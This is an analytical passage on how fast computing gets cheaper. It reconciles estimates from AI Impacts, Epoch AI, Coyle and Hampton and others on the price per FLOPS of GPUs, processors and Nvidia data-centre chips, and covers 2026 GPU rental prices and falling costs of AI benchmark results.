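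One-time hardware improvements are large enough to explain the faster price declines for half-precision and fused multiply-add operations. Over five years, a price that falls tenfold every 10 years ends up lower by a factor of 1.6 than one that takes 17 years. AMD's Vega chips of 2017 do two half-precision operations in the time of one single-precision operation, and one such doubling is more than enough to account for that difference. For fused multiply-add, AI Impacts estimated that some cards with Tensor Cores were about half an order of magnitude better than existing ones. Half-precision prices at the 10-year rate fall by another half an order of magnitude in five years. The two add up to one order of magnitude in five years, close to the measured 4.5 years. Much of the five-year headline figure therefore comes from a single jump, and extending it forward assumes that chipmakers will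 keep finding jumps of that size.

Tensor Cores also make it less plausible that real speed is a constant fraction of peak speed. AI Impacts quotes an engineer, Grigory Sapunov, who did not know of anyone who had come close to the advertised 120 trillion FLOPS on a real task.

### Why Wikipedia's list shows a faster fall

Wikipedia's list of cheap hardware seems to contradict the GPU studies. Its price per GFLOPS falls from $1.80 in March 2011 to $0.03 in October 2017, a tenfold drop every 3.7 years. AI Impacts set the list aside in 2017 because its recent entries seemed to overlap with the GPU data. On its page about the list, however, AI Impacts estimated that the latest tenfold drop took about 4.5 years.

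The list mixes types of arithmetic. The 2012 price is for double precision, and the last price is for half precision. Dividing each system's cost by its peak single-precision speed gives a more even series.

| Date | Main hardware | Listed price per GFLOPS | Single-precision price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Cluster of gaming hardware | $1.80 | precision not stated |
| August 2012 | Four Radeon 7970 cards | $0.75 | $0.19 |
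| December 2013 | Radeon R9 290 | $0.12 | $0.14 |
| January 2015 | Radeon R9 295X2 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| June 2017 | Radeon Vega Frontier Edition cards | $0.06 | about $0.11 |
| October 2017 | Three Radeon RX Vega 64 cards | $0.03 | $0.054 |

The June 2017 figure assumes two cards because that number fits the listed speed and cost. Correcting the October 2017 price to $0.054 raises the average time for a tenfold price drop since March 2011 from 3.7 years to 4.3. That is still much faster than the GPU studies found, and most of the remaining difference comes from the 2011 entry. The price drops almost tenfold in the 17 months from March 2011 to August 2012, then falls at a rate of tenfold every 9.5 years through October 2017. The later rate is just outside the range AI Impacts found in 2017.

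The 2011 entry is a poor guide to the cheapest hardware that year. It is for a complete $30,000 cluster, and its speed may be measured rather than peak, since the list mixes the two. At $1.80 per GFLOPS, it cost 13 times as much as the cheapest GPU at its release price. Comparing the cards alone at both ends of the period is fairer. AMD launched the Vega 64 at $499, so the three cards in the last system cost about $0.04 per GFLOPS. Starting from $0.135 in 2011 and adjusting for inflation, the price falls tenfold in just under 13 years, in line with Bergal's release prices.

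The list probably also contains the burst of progress that Grace wondered about. It has a small cluster of ordinary processors at $52 per GFLOPS in August 2007, and its next entry is the gaming hardware of 2011. Nvidia was already selling a GPU for computation in May 2007, the Tesla C870, which cost $1,499 for 346 GFLOPS, or $4.34 per GFLOPS at peak speed. Much of the fall between the two entries therefore came from changing the type of machine. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance* noted that Nvidia first released CUDA, its software for general computing on GPUs, in 2007, and that there had been little such computing before. A series made up only of GPUs excludes this switch, so it would show a slower rate than the list even if progress in chips had not slowed.

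Ordinary processors provide better evidence that growth in performance per dollar did slow. In April 2020 Bergal, in *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, used the processor benchmark Geekbench 5 to find the 95th percentile of performance per dollar for each year from 2006. It grew by 16 percent a year, or tenfold in about 16 years. Muehlhauser and Rieber's figure for 2000 to 2014 was much faster, at tenfold in four years, although they measured MIPS, and Bergal cautioned that it was unclear how closely different measures should agree. But the two periods overlap by eight years, and the apparent decline at the end of Muehlhauser and Rieber's series also suggests a slowdown.

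## Later datasets and current measurements, 2022 to 2026

In 2018 Ryan Carey, writing for AI Impacts, drew on its estimates to examine how long the computing used in the largest AI experiments could keep growing at its recent pace. He assumed that computing takes 4 to 12 years to become ten times cheaper. The lower end matches the 2015 estimate, and the upper end matches the 2017 estimate from Passmark. The wide range mattered little for his question because the computing used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold every year, and most of that growth had to come from higher spending at either rate.

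In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting when training a model to match the human brain would become affordable, which depended on how fast computing gets cheaper. She assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years around 2025, or grow tenfold every 8.3 years. This meant progress would speed up, since she estimated in a passage that Epoch AI quotes that the doubling time for roughly 2008 to 2018 was three to four years. That earlier rate is tenfold every 10 to 13 years, which is within AI Impacts' 2017 range.

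### Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, measured the trend on a larger dataset. It merged lists of 223 and 413 GPUs, removed duplicates, and dropped cards from before 2006 because it could not verify their speeds and they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. That left 470 cards from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released from 2006 to 2021. Speeds are single-precision peaks except in the last row below, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

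| GPUs | Number | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 8.2 (7.5–9.0) |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 9.8 (8.5–11.7) |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 6.9 (5.1–10.4) |
| Half precision | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 7.6 (5.6–12.0) |

The overall figure describes past improvement but almost exactly matches Cotra's forecast for the mid-2020s. The cards that researchers used for machine learning seem to have improved fastest, though the interval is wide enough to include the overall rate. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had simply become willing to pay for better cards, since their early choices were middling value and their later ones were among the best. It recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

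AI Impacts tracked the cheapest hardware, so its results are most comparable to the 9.8 years for the best-value cards. It estimated that the price of computing takes 12.5 years to fall tenfold using release prices, or 13.5 with a 2011 start, and 17 using shop prices. Switching from the average card to the best-value cards adds 1.6 years to the tenfold time, a different list of cards and slightly different dates add 2.7, the later start adds 1, and shop prices add 3.5. None of these choices is a mistake, because a laboratory that buys new cards at launch faces different prices from a buyer who waits for discounts.

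The two groups also disagreed about half precision. AI Impacts had found that the price of half-precision fused multiply-add fell tenfold every 4.5 years, while Epoch AI found no significant difference between half and single precision. Epoch AI suspected that AI Impacts' method explained the disagreement, because keeping only the best price at each date had left about nine data points. This objection is fair, and it also applies to AI Impacts' narrow interval. But the 2022 study does not settle the question, because it leaves out Tensor Cores, the units that produced most of the jump. Epoch AI also discarded the half-precision speeds of 20 cards as probable errors because they were about 60 times lower than the single-precision speeds. Those figures may have been correct, since Nvidia's GeForce 10 cards ran half precision at one sixty-fourth of their single-precision speed, although nobody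 would have bought such a card for half-precision work.

Two entries in Epoch AI's tables of earlier work need correcting. The tables list 7.7 years as the time for computing to get ten times cheaper, separately under AI Impacts and under Sandberg and Bostrom, but AI Impacts took the number from Sandberg and Bostrom, so it is a single estimate. For AI Impacts' 2020 study of single precision, the tables give 14.7 years, which is not in the study but is close to the midpoint of its figures for release prices and shop prices.

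### When progress slowed

A single rate for 2006 to 2021 doesn't show whether the pace changed during that period. Coyle and Hampton, economists at the University of Cambridge, looked for such changes in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain weak productivity growth since the mid-2000s.

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using processor benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. They linked successive versions of the benchmarks through machines with scores on more than one version. Each version has speed scores, which measure how long a machine takes to complete one task, and rate scores, which measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Rate scores fully reflect the capacity of chips with many cores. For GPUs, they reused Epoch AI's data on 470 cards.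 They then fitted a line to the logarithm of price and let its slope change in 2005 and 2015.

Their tables label the results as percentages, but the regressions use base-10 logarithms. A GPU "decline rate" of 14.2 therefore means that prices fall by 0.142 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold in 7 years. If prices fell by 14.2 percent a year, a tenfold fall would take 15 years. The table below shows how many years a tenfold fall takes.

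| Hardware | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, integer rate score | 3.9 | 9.1 | 20 |
| Processors, average of four scores | 5.1 | 11 | 71 |
| GPUs (from 2006) | no data | 7.0 | 12 |
| Both, weighted by their shares in supercomputers | 5.2 | 9.9 | 17 |

The 71-year figure is an outlier. One of the four scores, for floating-point speed, implies that computing became more expensive after 2015. Without that score, the average is 26 years.

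Coyle and Hampton concluded that the fall in prices had slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their own results for processors contradict this, since prices fell less than half as fast after 2005 as before on the average of the four scores. Performance on the rate scores, before dividing by price, did keep its pace until about 2015. The 2015 date also comes partly from how they set up the regression. They chose 2005 as a break because chipmakers could no longer shrink transistors without chips running hotter, and 2015 mainly to space the breaks evenly, so the regression can show that prices fell more slowly after 2015 than before, but not that the slowdown began that year.

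Even so, the paper helps with two disagreements. For ordinary processors, Coyle and Hampton's integer rate scores imply that computing took about 6 years to become ten times cheaper over Muehlhauser and Rieber's period and 11 over Bergal's, compared with the earlier estimates of 4 and 16. The slowdown was therefore real, but smaller than the earlier figures suggested. For GPUs, the estimate for the years after 2015 is 12 years (with an interval of 9 to 20), which is within AI Impacts' 2017 range. Epoch AI's larger dataset therefore gives a rate similar to AI Impacts' for the years around AI Impacts' GPU studies, and the faster overall rate comes partly from the years before 2015.

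The combined rate for the two kinds of chip depends on the share of computing that runs on GPUs, which nobody had measured. If that share was 1 percent in 2006 and grew 10 percent a year, the combined time for computing to become ten times cheaper after 2015 is 54 years. If the share grew 30 percent a year, the time is 12 years.

### The argument for super-exponential growth

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post from 2023, argues that doubling times of two to three years are misleading because they come from a single type of machine. Each type improves slowly at first, then faster, then levels off, and another type replaces it. Data on GPUs alone would include the levelling off but not the switch to the next type. The post extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 and fits a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking, reaching 0.93 years by 2023.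 The curve projects roughly a thousandfold gain in computing per dollar by 2030, compared with about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

The point about takeovers has some support in the burst of progress that came with the switch to GPUs, and in Nagy and colleagues' rejection of a constant long-run rate. The curve has much less support. Its author fitted it by eye, added only one machine to Kurzweil's data (AMD's RX 7600 graphics card), and asked readers to "take my word for it" that progress stayed on trend from 1995 to 2023.

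That one card fits the slow trend better. It cost $269.99 for 21.4 trillion FLOPS in single precision, or $0.0126 per GFLOPS. The lowest release price AI Impacts had found for early 2011 was about $0.135 per GFLOPS. Between the two, prices fell tenfold in 11 or 12 years, depending on the adjustment for inflation. The card lands near the curve on a chart that spans more than a century, but a tenfold error is hard to see at that scale.

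A commenter on the post, a former chip designer, made a similar check with Wikipedia's price list. Hundredfold gains took 6 years from 1997, then 9, then 11, so progress was slowing, although the curve predicted it would speed up. Progress from 2012 to 2023 was probably slower still, because the gain is only about 15-fold when the 2012 system is priced in single precision.

Lower-precision arithmetic is the obvious candidate to take over next, and counting it raises the latest figure for operations per dollar. Another commenter noted that Nvidia's RTX 4090, at about $1,600, peaks at 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is five times as many operations per dollar as the RX 7600 delivers. But an 8-bit operation does less than a single-precision one, and chipmakers can halve the number of bits only a few more times.

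### Purchase prices of AI chips

Most large AI systems now run on data-centre chips, which cost far more than graphics cards for games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of these chips, released from 2007 to 2025. Half-precision speed doubled every 1.43 years and single-precision speed every 1.67 years. Release prices doubled every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, by 41 percent a year at half precision and 31 percent at single precision. At those rates, speed per dollar increases tenfold in 6.7 and 8.5 years respectively.

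Memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which memory can feed data to the chip) improved much more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Per dollar, capacity grew 9 percent a year and bandwidth 8 percent, so a tenfold gain takes 27 years for capacity and 31 for bandwidth. The cost of running a program that spends its time waiting for data has fallen at a pace closer to that of memory than to that of FLOPS.

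The FLOPS figures also contain one-time gains. For half precision, Del Sozzo and colleagues used single-precision speeds before 2016, because these chips had no half-precision hardware, and Tensor Core speeds from 2017. Their single-precision series also switches to Tensor Cores from 2020, which run a 32-bit format that keeps fewer digits. They could not find release prices for about a third of the chips. They also did not adjust prices for inflation, which makes the growth per dollar slightly too low.

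Other recent estimates are similar. Epoch AI priced leading chips together with their share of an eight-GPU server, and found that performance per dollar improved by around 30 percent a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to Epoch AI's data and finds that the price of half-precision computing falls 30 percent a year, which is equivalent to a 43 percent gain in performance per dollar. That is closer to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41 percent than to Epoch AI's 30. When each chip is measured at the lowest precision its Tensor Cores support, the price falls 41 percent a year, or tenfold in 4.4 years.

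These trends give each chip equal weight, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI has since estimated average performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year in constant dollars, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Tenfold growth would take 5.8 years at this rate, or 4.5 to 7.5 years across the interval. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives 49 percent.

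Performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the three years of data include only one such change of generation, the growth rate depends heavily on where the series starts and stops. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40 percent a year. It would have risen nearly eightfold at the super-exponential curve's doubling time of 0.93 years. However, that curve is for the best-value hardware, while this series is an average that Nvidia's high margins hold down.

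The choice of precision matters here too. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so halving the bits and doubling the speed counts as no gain. But on Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, halving the bits can more than triple the speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 does 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. On Epoch AI's adjusted scale, the B300 is about 118 times as powerful as the P100 of 2016 if rated at 8 bits, and about 184 times if rated at 4 bits. Epoch AI gives "roughly 200 times" for the closely related GB300, so it appears to use the 4-bit speed. GB300s made up more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and rating them at 8 bits would lower the growth between the first and last quarters from 40 percent a year to about 30.

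### Rental prices in 2026

Many users rent chips by the hour, and rents often rose in the autumn of 2026. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an hour on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, cost $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that could not get enough newer chips were turning to the H100. A 22 percent rise cancels about seven months of progress at 41 percent a year.

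The cloud company Nebius then announced higher rental prices from 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. An H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. At the new prices, a B300 costs 2.1 times as much as an H100 and is about 2.3 times as fast at 8 bits. For work at that precision, a renter gets only about 8 percent more computing per dollar from hardware that is three years newer.

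The GPU rental market again raises AI Impacts' old problem of which price to use. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53 an hour, 29 percent above the $2.74 paid in actual transactions. By late November, it was also unclear whether rents were rising or falling. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported those changes over a single week. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

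A few months of rental prices cannot establish a trend, but rents can move in the opposite direction from purchase prices. Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's purchase price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Rents also cover electricity, cooling and buildings, costs that Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) and similar charts leave out.

### The price of a given AI result

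The cost of getting a particular result from an AI model has fallen far faster than the cost of hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running language models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of each model's input and output text by the lowest available price, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

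The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.4 to 11.5. The factor was 11.7 for competition mathematics and 4.7 for software engineering, though the software engineering data cover so few models that they are consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the decline as 5- to 10-fold a year, which would make a given result ten times cheaper in 12 to 17 months. Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and wrote much more text per answer.

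To separate out the effect of hardware, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. The cost of reaching a given GPQA score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the improvement in hardware, they got a factor of 3.2, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

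They divided by a hardware factor of 1.43, which corresponds to a 30 percent annual fall in price. Their source, however, was Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.3. With 1.3, the algorithmic factor is 3.5, and hardware accounts for about 17 percent of the fall on a logarithmic scale instead of 23 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) repeats the split as about 1.3 for hardware and 3.22 for algorithms, but those multiply to 4.2, not the measured 4.6.

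Either factor may be wrong, because the split assumes that the cost of running a model follows peak FLOPS per dollar. If a provider saves money by moving a model to 4-bit arithmetic on a newer chip, the method counts much of the saving as algorithmic, even though the saving required new hardware. Memory bandwidth per dollar improved by only about 8 percent a year, so where bandwidth is the limit, hardware's share of the fall is smaller than 17 percent.
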